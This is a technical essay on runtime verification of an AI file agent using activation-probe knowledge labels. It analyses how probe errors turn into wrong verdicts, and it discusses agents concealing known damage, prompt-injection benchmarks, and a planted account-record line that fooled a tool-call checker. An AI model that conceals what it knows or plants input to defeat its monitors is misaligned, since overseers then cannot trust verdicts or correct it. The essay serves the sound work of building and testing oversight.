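Whether this is worth the effort depends on why the owner wrote K copy. An owner who only wants to avoid losing files can require G(delete → copy), which the file server can check without a probe. In both the lucky guess and the outdated listing, the agent satisfies this rule and no file is lost. An owner who wants to catch an agent that will lose a file next time needs to require knowledge, not just true belief.

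### Introspection

A thresholded label doesn't settle whether the two introspection laws, K p → K K p and ¬K p → K ¬K p, hold, because the verifier has no score for K K copy. The developer could reuse the K copy label for K K copy, but that would make the first law true by stipulation, and the owner would learn nothing about the agent. Asking the agent whether it knows of a copy is no substitute, because the model that answered YES to every question had the relevant information in its activations but didn't show it in its answers. According to earlier work that Dies and colleagues cite, language models don't reliably distinguish belief, knowledge and fact, so a probe trained on "the agent knows that it knows" might only detect "the agent knows".

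The law that an agent knows what it doesn't know is even less plausible. At step 1 of the trace, the agent has only been told to tidy a folder. It doesn't know of a second copy, but it may not have considered whether one exists, in which case its activations need not contain anything about it. A low score can also occur either because the agent has no view or because it believes there is no copy. A probe with only two classes cannot distinguish these cases, so the checker must not treat ¬K p as K ¬p.

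### What the checker may infer

If the checker treats K copy as an opaque label, a Boolean value with no internal structure, then the result of ordinary propositional and temporal reasoning can be wrong only if a label it depends on is wrong. For example, if the labels for p and q are both "knows", K p ∧ K q is true, and if the label for p is "knows" at step 5, F K p is true at step 2. Progression also works as before. The following steps can introduce new errors because they use the meaning of K, though they look just as harmless.

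| Inference | Why it can fail on thresholded labels | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| K p, so p | some labels above the threshold are wrong | a check of p against reliable logs |
| K p and K q, so K(p ∧ q) | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 is below 0.9 | a separate score for the conjunction |
| K p and K(p → q), so K q | premises at 0.92 can give a conclusion at 0.84 | a separate score for q |
| K(p ∧ q), so K p | separately scored statements need not be coherent | scores adjusted to one distribution |
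| K ¬p, so not K p | p and ¬p may both score above the threshold | scores for the pair that add up to 1 |
| K p, so K p′ for an equivalent p′ | word order and phrasing change the score | one fixed wording for each atom |
| K p, so K K p | no score exists for K K p | a second probe with its own labels |

These mistakes are easy to make without noticing. An owner who argues that R1 prevents data loss assumes K p → p. With an opaque label, a satisfied R1 means only that the verifier's label was "knows" at every deletion, and the copy may still be missing. A tool that rewrites ten separate atoms as a single K over all ten files changes the requirement, because the ten atoms can all be true while the single atom is false.

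The worst outcome comes from applying the axioms to inconsistent labels. In the archive with one damaged file, the verifier has a "knows it is intact" label for each of the 100 files. If the checker applies K p → p to these labels, it concludes that all 100 files are intact, which contradicts the backup log. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a theorem prover could then derive "satisfied" or "violated" for any requirement. Treating the labels as opaque Boolean values avoids this, because without the axiom they cannot contradict the log. A simple precaution is to give the atoms plain names such as *knows_copy*, so that no tool parses them as containing a knowledge operator and applies its axioms.

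The laws are still useful as tests of the probe. A developer can score p with ¬p, a conjunction with its parts, and the same statement in several wordings, and count how often the labels break a law. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, this needs no ground truth, so it works on unlabelled traces from the owner's folders. Frequent failures mean that some labels are wrong. Passing the tests shows less, because other properties obey the same laws. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of "most Westerners believe this sentence". For the file agent, a probe that detected only what a typical backup folder contains could be just as coherent.

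## How wrong labels become wrong verdicts

Any threshold will produce some wrong knowledge labels. The effect of a wrong label on the verdict varies with where the knowledge atom appears in the formula and how many labels the verdict depends on.

### Polarity

A knowledge atom has positive polarity in a formula if changing it from false to true, at any step, can make the formula true but never false. It has negative polarity if the change can make the formula false but never true. Once every arrow a → b is rewritten as ¬a ∨ b, an atom under an even number of negations is positive, and an atom under an odd number is negative.

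- **R1** becomes G(¬delete ∨ K copy). There is no negation above K copy, so it is positive.
- **R2** becomes G(¬K corrupt ∨ report). There is one negation above K corrupt, so it is negative.

Temporal operators preserve polarity. Making φ true at additional steps can make G φ, F φ and O φ true at additional steps, but never false where they were true. The same applies to φ U ψ when either φ or ψ becomes true at additional steps.

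A false positive changes an atom from false to true. If the atom is positive, this can only change the verdict from "violated" to "satisfied", so the only error it can cause is an unsound verdict. A false negative on a positive atom can only change the verdict from "satisfied" to "violated", so it can cause only a false alarm. For a negative atom, the effects are reversed. A verifier with no false positives on positive atoms and no false negatives on negative atoms therefore never returns an unsound verdict, however many errors of the other kinds it makes.

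One threshold cannot be cautious in both directions, and this becomes a practical problem when two requirements share an atom. Suppose the owner adds a third requirement:

- **R3:** G(overwrite → K corrupt). The agent overwrites an archived file only if it knows that the file is corrupt.

K corrupt is positive in R3 and negative in R2. Suppose its probe has the error rates from the earlier table of 1,000 deletions. With the cutoff at 0.99, α is 1.6% and β is 47.2%, so the verifier passes very few unjustified overwrites (R3) but misses nearly half of the steps where the agent conceals damage (R2). With the cutoff at 0.60, β falls to 3.2%, but α rises to 29.6%, so the verifier passes many more unjustified overwrites. The owner can avoid this trade-off only by giving each requirement its own label.

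Classical fault diagnosis has a stricter ideal. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines a diagnoser as a function that detects every fault within a fixed number of steps and never raises a false alarm. When scores for steps where the agent knows something overlap with scores for steps where it doesn't, no threshold can meet both conditions.

### Error rates over a whole trace

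How often the verdict is wrong depends on the length of the trace. The formulas below assume that α and β are the same at every step that matters and errors at different steps are independent. Independence is doubtful, as the garbled listing example showed, but assuming it gives a baseline.

Take R1 and a trace with n deletions, where the agent knew of a copy every time. The checker certifies the trace only if all n labels are "knows", which has probability (1 − β)<sup>n</sup>. So

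P(rejected | compliant) = 1 − (1 − β)<sup>n</sup>.

With β = 0.05 and 20 deletions, the checker rejects 64% of compliant traces.

| β | 5 deletions | 20 deletions | 100 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 21.9% | 71% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The last row uses the β of the cutoff that earlier minimised the owner's losses. That calculation counted ten minutes for each false alarm on a single deletion, which is reasonable if the owner looks at the flagged files one by one. An owner who throws out the whole session after a "violated" verdict faces very different losses and needs a much lower β. Keeping false rejections to 5% over 20 deletions requires a β of about 0.26%.

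Now suppose the agent did not know of a copy at k of the n deletions. The checker certifies this trace only if it wrongly labels all k violations "knows" and correctly labels the other n − k deletions:

P(certified | k violations) = α<sup>k</sup>(1 − β)<sup>n−k</sup>.

With α = β = 0.05, one violation and 20 deletions, the checker accepts the trace 1.9% of the time. This rate is below α only because the checker rejects so many traces. The label at the violating deletion is wrong 5% of the time, and in 62% of those cases a false alarm at one of the other 19 deletions gets the trace rejected anyway. The verdict is then correct by luck, but the checker has flagged the wrong file. An owner who looks up that file in the archive will find a copy and may well dismiss the alarm.

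R2 depends on many more labels, because it uses K corrupt at every step without a report. If there are m such steps and the agent knows of no corruption at any of them, the probability of a false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)<sup>m</sup>. With α = 1% and m = 100, this is 63%. Keeping it to 5% requires an α of about 0.05%. To demonstrate a rate that low, the developer would need nearly 6,000 labelled not-knowing steps with no errors.

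If the agent also conceals damage at k steps and the probe's errors are independent, the checker certifies the trace with probability β<sup>k</sup>(1 − α)<sup>m</sup>. Even with a β of 50%, concealment over ten steps would escape detection only about once in 1,000 traces. But independence is least believable here, because whatever hides the knowledge from the probe at one step probably hides it at the next, so the real rate may be higher.

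### Errors that cancel

Other operators combine the labels differently. Take the formula

G(delete → O K copy),

which permits a deletion if the agent knows of a copy now or knew of one at an earlier step. In the original trace, the agent knows of the copy at steps 3, 4 and 5 and deletes the file at step 5. The checker raises a false alarm only if none of the five labels is "knows", which has probability (1 − α)²β³. With both rates at 5%, that is about 0.01%, compared with 5% for R1 on the same trace.

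Wrong labels can also cancel out. Suppose four of the five labels are wrong, with "knows" at step 1 and "does not know" at steps 3, 4 and 5. The checker still returns the correct verdict, "satisfied".

But false positives now accumulate. If an agent deletes a file at step 20 without ever learning of a copy, one wrong "knows" label by then is enough for the deletion to pass the check. With α at 5%, this happens in 64% of such traces, while R1 would pass only 5% of them. A developer who writes "once" to make the check more tolerant of missed knowledge therefore needs a much lower α.

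### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Working out such probabilities by hand becomes tedious for nested formulas or for an agent whose behaviour varies. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) gives a general method. In its example, a car approaches a sidewalk with a pedestrian, some other object or nothing on it. A classifier labels the scene at every step, and the controller treats the label as true.

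The method starts from a confusion matrix C, where C(i, j) is the probability that the classifier returns label i when the true class is j. For a knowledge atom the matrix is simply α and β written out:

| | Agent knows | Agent does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Label "knows" | 1 − β | α |
| Label "does not know" | β | 1 − α |

The construction has four steps:

1. Fix what is really on the sidewalk, and the car's starting position and speed.
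2. For every state of the car and every possible label, look up the state to which the controller moves the car.
3. Add the probability of that label, given the true class, to the probability of that move.
4. Pass the resulting Markov chain to a probabilistic model checker, which computes the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

Badithela and colleagues prove that this result equals the probability that the car itself satisfies the formula, given their model of it. In one example, the classifier recognises a pedestrian 10 times in 15, reports another object twice and reports nothing three times. The car slows down for other objects as well as for pedestrians, so mistaking a pedestrian for a box does no harm until the very end. Starting at a speed of 10, the car must get one of the two harmless labels at each of the first nine steps and the right label at the tenth, which has probability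 (12/15)<sup>9</sup> × 10/15 ≈ 0.089. (The paper prints 0.895, apparently a misplaced decimal point.)

Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's precision and recall. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when there was no pedestrian. No setting was best for every requirement, just as R2 and R3 conflict over K corrupt.

The method needs two changes for the file agent. A wrong knowledge label affects only the checker's verdict, whereas a wrong label in the car example affects what the car does. The agent's knowledge also changes during a run, unlike the object on the sidewalk. The chain therefore has to track both the truth about the agent and the state of the checker. For R1, two bits are enough: whether the agent has violated the requirement and whether the checker has raised an alarm.

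Suppose the agent deletes without knowing of a copy 1% of the time, and α = β = 0.05. From the state with no violation and no alarm, one deletion leads to:

- no violation and no alarm, with probability 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405
- a false alarm, with probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495
- an undetected violation, with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005
- a detected violation, with probability 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095

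After 20 deletions, the probabilities are as follows.

| | Verdict "satisfied" | Verdict "violated" |
|---|---|---|
| Trace complies with R1 | 29.3% | 52.5% |
| Trace violates R1 | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A "satisfied" verdict is much more reliable here than a "violated" one. About 1% of the certified traces contain a violation, while three quarters of the rejected traces comply.

The 1% figure is the weak point. The car's dynamics follow known equations, but nobody has equations for when a language model lists a folder, learns something or deletes a file. A developer can only count how often these things happened in past traces and hope that the owner's folders are similar to the ones in those traces.

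### When the error rates are estimates

The Markov chain also treats α and β as exact, although a developer can only estimate them from counts. Suppose the probe makes no false positives in 300 not-knowing cases, so the estimated α is zero. The chain then gives R2 a false-alarm probability of zero. But by the 3/n bound given earlier, the true α could still be about 1%, and at that rate R2 would raise a false alarm on 63% of compliant traces with 100 unreported steps.

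The estimate of β is still imprecise after a few observed errors. If the probe misses 5 of 100 knowing deletions, a 95% confidence interval for β runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. The share of compliant 20-deletion traces that the checker rejects could then be anything from 28% to 91%.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, build this uncertainty into the model. Their example is a car that should brake for an obstacle, and the rate at issue is the probability that the car's detector sees the obstacle. They proceed as follows:

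1. **Divide the situations into bins**, here by distance to the obstacle.
2. **Compute a confidence interval for each bin.** They use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which contain the true rate at least as often as the stated confidence. To be 95% sure that all the intervals hold at once, they divide the 5% risk equally among the bins, so ten bins need 99.5% confidence each.
3. **Widen the intervals.** A bin's interval covers only its average detection rate, but a detector works better at one end of a bin than at the other. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic curve of detection against distance, measure how much it rises or falls within the bin, and extend the interval by that amount at both ends.
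4. **Compute the range of outcomes.** In the resulting model, called an interval Markov decision process, each transition probability can take any value in its interval. A model checker returns the lowest and highest probability that the car stays safe.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, the true probability of safety lies in this range. The proof assumes that the widening in step 3 covers the real variation within each bin, which they say largely held in their experiments. It also assumes that the model of the car and its controller includes every possible behaviour.

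One test of the method used a simulated detector with a known true detection rate and a car starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The full method's range contained the measured safety probability at every bin width tested. Without the widening, the range contained it only when the bins were very narrow. But narrow bins each contain fewer examples, so their error rates are less certain. If a developer splits 300 error-free cases evenly across ten bins, each bin has 30, and the upper limit on its error rate at 99.5% confidence is about 16%.

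Context length would be a natural way to divide the file agent's steps, since the Gemini probes' error rates changed drastically on long prompts. The model of the system is a harder requirement to meet. Cleaveland and colleagues could include every possible movement of a car, but a model that includes every possible tool call of an agent would probably give a range too wide to be useful.

### Correcting a violation rate

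An owner with thousands of traces may care less about individual verdicts than about how often the agent violates R1. The verifier's errors distort this rate, but it is possible to correct for them. Here the positive result is the verdict "violated". Let TPR be the share of violating traces that the verifier rejects, FPR the share of compliant traces that it rejects, and π the true share of violating traces. Then

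observed = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR,

and solving for π gives

π = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way for language models that grade other models' answers and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

The correction must use the FPR and TPR of the whole verdict, not those of a single knowledge label. Suppose each trace has 20 deletions, α = β = 0.05, and 10% of the traces contain a single violation. The formulas for R1 give an FPR of 64.2% and a TPR of 98.1%, so the verifier rejects 67.5% of all traces. With these rates, the correction gives the correct 10%. With the label's rates, an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 95%, a developer would conclude that nearly 70% of the traces contain a violation. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judge models that check the work of transaction agents, acknowledges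 a similar mismatch. Its calculation needed the judge's recall for single turns but used its recall for patterns of error, so the paper presents the result only as an order of magnitude.

The denominator is Youden's index for the verdict. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this index is small. In the example the index is 0.34, and measuring the FPR as 60% instead of 64.2% would double the estimate to 20%. With 100 deletions per trace, the verifier rejects almost everything, so the index falls below 0.01 and the observed rate gives almost no information about the agent.

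Real calibration sets are often too small for the correction. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity (1 − FPR) for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used the correction to compare two versions of a system. The difference shrank from 0.113 to 0.032, with an interval from −0.146 to 0.197, so it was unclear which version had the higher rate.

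Even when the rates are known exactly, the correction cannot fix individual verdicts. In the example with 20 deletions, the verifier rejects about 675 of 1,000 traces. The correction estimates that about 98 of these are real violations and 577 are false alarms, but it cannot identify which ones. From the verdict alone, every rejected trace has the same 14.5% probability of containing a violation. An overall rate can also hide wrong verdicts because opposite errors partly cancel. The judge model in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 24 wrong judgements, 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which lowered the overall rate by only four percentage points.

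### Propositions taken from tool calls

A verifier without a probe can have wrong labels too. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* measured this on recorded traces from two public collections. AgentDojo contains attacks that plant instructions in what an agent reads, such as an email, and also ordinary runs. STAC contains chains of harmless-looking tool calls that end in a harmful one. The study checked five requirements of the form

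G(risky → O approved),

one for each class of risky action, such as deleting, paying or sending. Its atoms come from keywords in the names of tools. For example, any tool with "delete" or "purge" in its name counts as destructive.

On runs by GPT-4o, at least one requirement failed in 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and in 29.3% of the ordinary runs. On STAC, the checker flagged 347 of 483 chains, or 71.8%. Three other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged the same number when given the same events. The temporal reasoning therefore seems sound, and the uncertainty is in the atoms and the requirements.

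The keyword labels had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.84 against a hand-made classification of 54 tools. The researchers also repeated the analysis with four different assignments of tools to classes. Detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and the share of ordinary runs flagged ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

Two early keyword mistakes show how polarity affects the verdict. The keyword "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, matched unrelated Slack tools, and some tools that only read data counted as approvals or payments. Falsely labeling a tool as an approval can hide a violation because the atom *approved* is positive, while falsely labeling one as a payment can raise a false alarm because *risky* is negative. Correcting the keywords raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of ordinary runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

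Most of the remaining 29.3% probably comes from the requirement itself rather than from wrong labels. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so an agent that sends an email exactly as its user asked still violates the formula. Even with better labels, the formula could not separate such runs from attacks.

The study's counts also allow a test of the rate correction. The checker flagged 34.3% of the 6,680 runs with a planted instruction. If a developer who did not know how many of these attacks had succeeded applied the correction with a TPR of 70.1% and the 29.3% FPR from ordinary runs, the estimate would be 12%. The true share was 28.9%. The FPR from ordinary runs was too high for this purpose, because the checker flagged only 19.8% of the runs where the attack failed. The TPR and FPR both have to come from the same kind of traces as the observed rate.

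An attacker can also cause wrong labels deliberately. A more lenient version of the requirement for bank transfers flagged only payments to recipients that had not appeared earlier in account data. It flagged fewer ordinary banking runs (24.0% instead of 44.0%) but also caught fewer successful attacks (70.0% instead of 79.2%). Adding one line that looked like an account record made the checker treat the attacker's account as known in 94% of the 403 attack runs it had flagged. The researchers then changed the atom to accept only values returned by a lookup the agent itself had made, and none of the planted lines worked. On traces without planted lines, both versions of the atom had the same detection and false-alarm rates, so testing on ordinary traces would not have revealed the weakness. A probe may have a similar weakness. If an attacker can write a tool result that makes the probe return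 a high score for K copy, α measured on ordinary deletions is a poor guide to how often this will succeed.

### Learned events in PrefixGuard

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a probe because it learns its labels from data, though it too uses only the visible trace. It converts each step of an agent's run into a record of the action and its result, and a small network assigns the record to one of 16 or 32 event types. The network learns these types during training, using whichever grouping best helps predict that the run will fail.

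In PrefixGuard, a recurrent network receives the probabilities of all the event types and estimates the risk of failure after each step. A finite automaton receives only the most probable type, much as a threshold keeps only "knows" or "does not know". The automaton is easier to inspect and to combine with temporal formulas, and on average it retained 90.9% of the network's score for ranking risky runs above safe ones. Discarding the probabilities seems to reduce performance only modestly here, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the automaton also merges different histories into a few states.

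Huang and colleagues then checked five rules for a retail agent on the automaton, for example that the agent may cancel only a pending order. The rules needed atoms with a definite meaning, which the learned events lack, so they added facts from the recorded tool calls. Because the automaton can combine parts of different runs into a path that no agent took, they checked every flagged violation against the original trace before counting it. After this check, 21 of 265 successful runs and 19 of 94 failed runs contained a violation.

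Such a check removes false alarms but cannot find violations that the automaton missed. It is also much less conclusive for R1 and R2, because a trace shows whether an order was pending but not whether the file agent took in what it read.

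## Errors that repeat along a trace

The formulas for whole traces treated a probe's errors at different steps as independent. In practice, the probe performs much the same task many times in a single trace. Under R2, the verifier scores the same statement, "the archived file is corrupt", at every step without a report. The agent's context may grow only from 20,000 tokens to 20,200 between steps, so the probe often reads similar activations and returns a similar score. If an oddly formatted log caused the probe to make an error at step 10, that log is probably still in the context at step 40.

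A single context can badly mislead a probe. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to predict whether a yes-or-no answer is factual, using general questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They put some of these questions after a prompt announcing "opposite day" so that the classifier would not simply learn which answer suited the conversation. They then replayed one conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which a model talks about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The classifier's scores stayed much the same for general questions, but for questions about the conversation's topic, false answers scored higher than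 factual ones.

A conversation that Gemma itself had produced led to similar changes, while a science-fiction story clearly framed as a story had a much weaker effect. The classifier may not be at fault, because the model may have changed what it represents as true. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role cued by the conversation. The classifier's results on general questions did not reveal these changes, which is a problem for developers. A probe for K corrupt could pass a spot check on unrelated facts in the middle of a trace and still be wrong about the archive at every step. But backup logs are much less strange than these conversations, and it is unclear how often an ordinary agent trace would have this effect.

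### Bounds that hold under any dependence

Suppose a probe makes an error with probability α at each of n steps. An error somewhere in the trace is at least as likely as an error at the first step, and at most as likely as the n probabilities added together:

α ≤ P(at least one error) ≤ min(1, nα).

For α = 0.01 and n = 50, the share of traces with at least one error can range from 1% to 50%, and is 39% if errors are independent. The average number of errors per trace is 0.5 in every case. At the lower limit, one trace in a hundred has 50 errors and the rest have none. At the upper limit, half of all traces have exactly one error and the rest have none.

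If the agent knows of no damage at 50 unreported steps, this is also the range for R2's false-alarm rate. Errors that occur together lower this rate because they affect fewer traces. But when the agent violates a requirement repeatedly, such errors can cause all the violations to be missed, and the only guarantee is that this is no more likely than missing any particular one.

The table shows both effects for probes with a false-negative rate β of 5% and no false positives.

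| How the missed knowledge is spread | Compliant R1 trace with 20 deletions: rejected | R2 trace with damage concealed at 10 steps: certified |
|---|---|---|
| No two misses in the same trace | 100% | 0% |
| Independent misses | 64% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| Every step missed in 4% of traces, about 1% of steps missed in the others | 22% | 4% |
| Every step missed in 5% of traces, none in the others | 5% | 5% |

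A developer who pools the labelled steps from all traces would measure the same β in every row. The third row seems the most realistic, since the probe errs throughout in some contexts and only occasionally in others. In that row, the independence formula predicts three times as many false rejections as occur, and a practically zero risk of missed concealment when the actual risk is 4%.

### Reward machines with unreliable propositions

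The clearest worked example of this problem comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies simulated robots and grid-world agents, not language models. A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks an agent's progress through a task and determines its rewards. Like a checker that uses progression, it reads the truth values of some propositions at each step and keeps only a summary of the past. The paper examines what happens when the agent has only an unreliable detector for those propositions.

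In its running example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Some cells of the grid contain gold and others contain iron pyrite, which is worthless, and the robot can't tell the two apart. It has only a probability for each cell. For the two pyrite cells, this probability is 0.6 and 0.3. The reward machine needs to track whether the robot has gold yet. Li and colleagues compare three ways of doing this:

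- **Naive** thresholds each proposition. If the probability of gold is at least 0.5, the machine moves to the state "has gold". After digging at the pyrite cell with probability 0.6, the robot is certain that it has gold.
- **Independent Belief Updating (IBU)** keeps a probability for each state of the machine and updates it at every step, as if each label were a separate piece of luck.
- **Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM)** skips the propositions and predicts the state of the machine directly from the whole history.

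IBU looks like an obvious improvement on thresholding because it keeps the uncertainty. Its failure is easiest to see when the robot digs repeatedly at the cell with probability 0.3. If b is the current probability that the robot has gold, each dig changes it to

b + (1 − b) × 0.3,

which gives 1 − 0.7<sup>k</sup> after k digs.

| Digs at the same cell | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of having gold, according to IBU | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
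| Correct probability, given what the robot knows | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so the second dig can't succeed if the first one failed. The value 0.3 may be perfectly calibrated for each individual dig. The mistake is in how IBU combines the values, so better calibration would not correct it.

### Which methods can be right in principle

Li and colleagues call a method consistent if, given the best possible detector, it always computes the correct probability for each state of the machine. All three methods are consistent when the agent can observe everything relevant about its environment, because a perfect detector then leaves nothing uncertain. Only TDM is still consistent when part of the environment is hidden.

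The counterexample for Naive is a world that is always in the same one of two equally likely conditions, with nothing ever showing which. The correct probability that the machine has advanced is 0.5, which a method that picks a single state cannot represent.

For IBU, they change the example so that each observation has an even chance of revealing whether a proposition A holds. The machine advances as soon as A holds, and it can't go back. If the first observation reveals nothing, the correct probability that the machine has advanced is 0.5. If the next observation reveals that A has been false all along, the correct probability falls to 0. IBU can't reach 0 because it only moves probability along the machine's transitions, and none leads back.

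The same would happen with R1, since a violated G requirement stays violated. Suppose a score of 0.71 at a deletion puts the probability of a violation at 0.29. If the agent's next message shows that it had taken in the listing before it deleted the file, a correct calculation would lower that probability, but IBU cannot.

TDM is consistent almost by definition, because a perfect detector for it would output the right answer. The result doesn't show that training will produce a nearly perfect detector.

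### What the agents did

In the experiments, the methods led to recognisably different behaviour.

| Task | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine gold and deliver it | usually digs at the pyrite cell with probability 0.6, then heads for the depot | digs repeatedly in the same places | digs at several different cells |
| Fetch a package past a traffic light | often reverses through the red light | waits for green | waits for green |
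| Clean a kitchen before leaving the house | enters and cleans | often wanders outside and never cleans | enters and cleans |

The agent at the traffic light has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light while reversing. The chance of red is usually below 50%, so Naive labels every such crossing "no violation", and the agent learns to cross in reverse. In the kitchen task, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already. IBU counts every step outside the kitchen as another chance, so its probability that a chore is done rises to 1 − (2/3)<sup>t</sup> after t steps, or 98% after ten. Naive happens to do well there because it assumes that no chore is done until the agent sees otherwise. So keeping probabilities is not always safer than thresholding.

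TDM performed about as well as an agent with access to the true propositions in all the tasks, while agents that had only a memory and no reward machine made little progress. On 100 test runs per task, TDM also gave the most accurate probabilities for the reward machine's state. But in the gold task, TDM was a handwritten rule that updates the probability only on the first dig at a cell, and in the others it learned from 2,000 runs labelled with the machine's true state.

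In another task, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. Agents using any of the three methods learned to do this, although only TDM gave accurate probabilities on randomly generated runs. Agents could probably learn despite inaccurate probabilities because the car can drive closer when it is unclear whether it has reached a pillar. A verifier cannot gather more observations from a finished trace, so good task performance is weak evidence that a method's probabilities are accurate enough to base a verdict on.

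### A later study that keeps the independence assumption

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, by Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), goes further by learning the reward machine itself from unreliable labels. Its method, Prob-IRM, still uses independent updating, and the paper gives an example of the resulting error. A simulated agent in an office has a coffee detector that is right 99% of the time, both when there is a coffee machine and when there isn't. Only 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine, so when the detector fires, the probability that the agent has reached one is only 0.65. If the agent stays where it is and the detector fires twice more, that probability rises to 0.88 and then 0.96, although the agent has learned nothing new.

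Parac and colleagues report that this had minimal practical impact. However, they measured impact by the reward that agents collected, and the car in the pillar task shows that an agent can do well with inaccurate probabilities. In one of their experiments, probability also built up harmfully. When all the relevant detectors were unreliable, agents with a correct, handwritten machine did worse than agents with a learned one. A little probability leaked into the state "task complete" at every step, which could end a long attempt early. The learned machine happened to slow the leak.

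They also tested thresholding with detectors whose positive readings were right 80% of the time. A threshold of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 rejected every detection, so the method could learn nothing.

When they replaced the random detectors with trained linear classifiers, which are closer to a probe, agents fell short of the best performance with both the learned machine and the handwritten one. Some of these classifiers were inaccurate, so repeated errors may not be the cause. But a fixed classifier makes the same mistake every time it receives the same input.

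### From probable labels to a probable verdict

R2 has the same structure as the gold problem. Suppose the calibrated score for K corrupt is 0.1 at each of 22 steps without a report. Treating these scores as independent gives a 90% probability that the agent knew of the damage at some point and concealed it. But if the agent read the backup log once and either noticed the damage or didn't, all 22 scores concern the same fact, and the probability may be no higher than 10%.

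Treating the scores as repeated readings of one fact can also lead to errors. Suppose a trace has three steps and the agent is equally likely to know or not know before any probe reading. A score of 0.1 then multiplies the odds of knowing by 1/9.

| Assumption about three scores of 0.1 | Probability that the agent knew at one or more steps |
|---|---|
| Its knowledge is a fresh chance at every step | 27% |
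| Its knowledge stays the same, and the three readings have independent errors | 0.14% |
| Its knowledge stays the same, and the readings repeat one another | 10% |

The middle row multiplies the odds by 1/9 three times, as if the three probe readings were independent evidence. If the probe reads nearly the same activations each time, the second and third readings add little to the first.

For R1 too, a probability for each label does not determine the probability of the verdict. In the earlier folder of ten files, each with a score of 0.95, the probability that all ten labels were right ranged from 50% to 95%, depending on how the errors overlapped. If the agent deletes all ten files, the probability that the trace complies with R1 has the same range. Summing over every possible sequence of labels doesn't solve this, because the sum requires a probability for each whole sequence.

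### Measuring errors on whole traces

The most direct remedy is to run the verifier on complete traces whose true status the developer has established and count the wrong verdicts. This captures the dependence between errors without anyone having to describe it, but each trace counts as only one case, however many steps it has. By the 3/n rule, 300 compliant traces without a false alarm show that the false-alarm rate is below about 1%. Missed violations require a separate count on violating traces, which are harder to find. Both results apply only to traces of similar length and kind, so a false-alarm rate measured on 50-step traces may not hold for 500-step traces.

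Samples of single steps are also worth less than they seem. The earlier estimate that a developer needs nearly 6,000 error-free steps to show an α of 0.05% assumed 6,000 separate cases. If the steps come from 120 traces with 50 steps each, and errors always affect a whole trace, the developer really has 120 cases and can claim only that α is below 2.5%. For anything in between, survey statisticians divide the number of steps by

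1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of steps per trace and ρ is the correlation between errors at two steps of the same trace. With ρ = 0.2, the 6,000 steps are worth about 560.

### Modelling the dependence

A developer can instead model how errors are correlated within a trace. The mixture in the third row of the earlier table is a minimal model of this kind. Its two parameters are the share of misled traces and the error rate in the rest. Estimating them still requires several labelled steps from each of many traces, but the developer can then calculate error rates for other trace lengths and formulas.

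Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, add a different kind of structure. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, labels the propositions in pictures of a simulated scene. The researchers estimate its true- and false-positive rates for each proposition on labelled runs. They also specify which propositions can hold together in each state of the reward machine, and in what order events can happen. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, for example, a false "drawer open" label can't complete the task early. These are the success rates on the robot-arm tasks, where labels were least reliable:

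| Task | Naive | IBU | With added structure | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

IBU did no better than thresholding on any of these tasks, and the added structure recovered most of the loss on all but one. That task depends on recognising a closed drawer and window, which the labeller did least reliably. In the two other environments, the labels were accurate enough that the methods performed almost the same.

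A verifier could use similar facts about the file agent. For example, the agent can't know of damage before it has read anything about the archived file. But Parac and Ardon model structure in the world, not in the labeller's mistakes. Their update treats errors at different steps as independent given the truth, so if a probe repeated one mistake throughout a trace, the update would count each repetition as further evidence that the probe was right.

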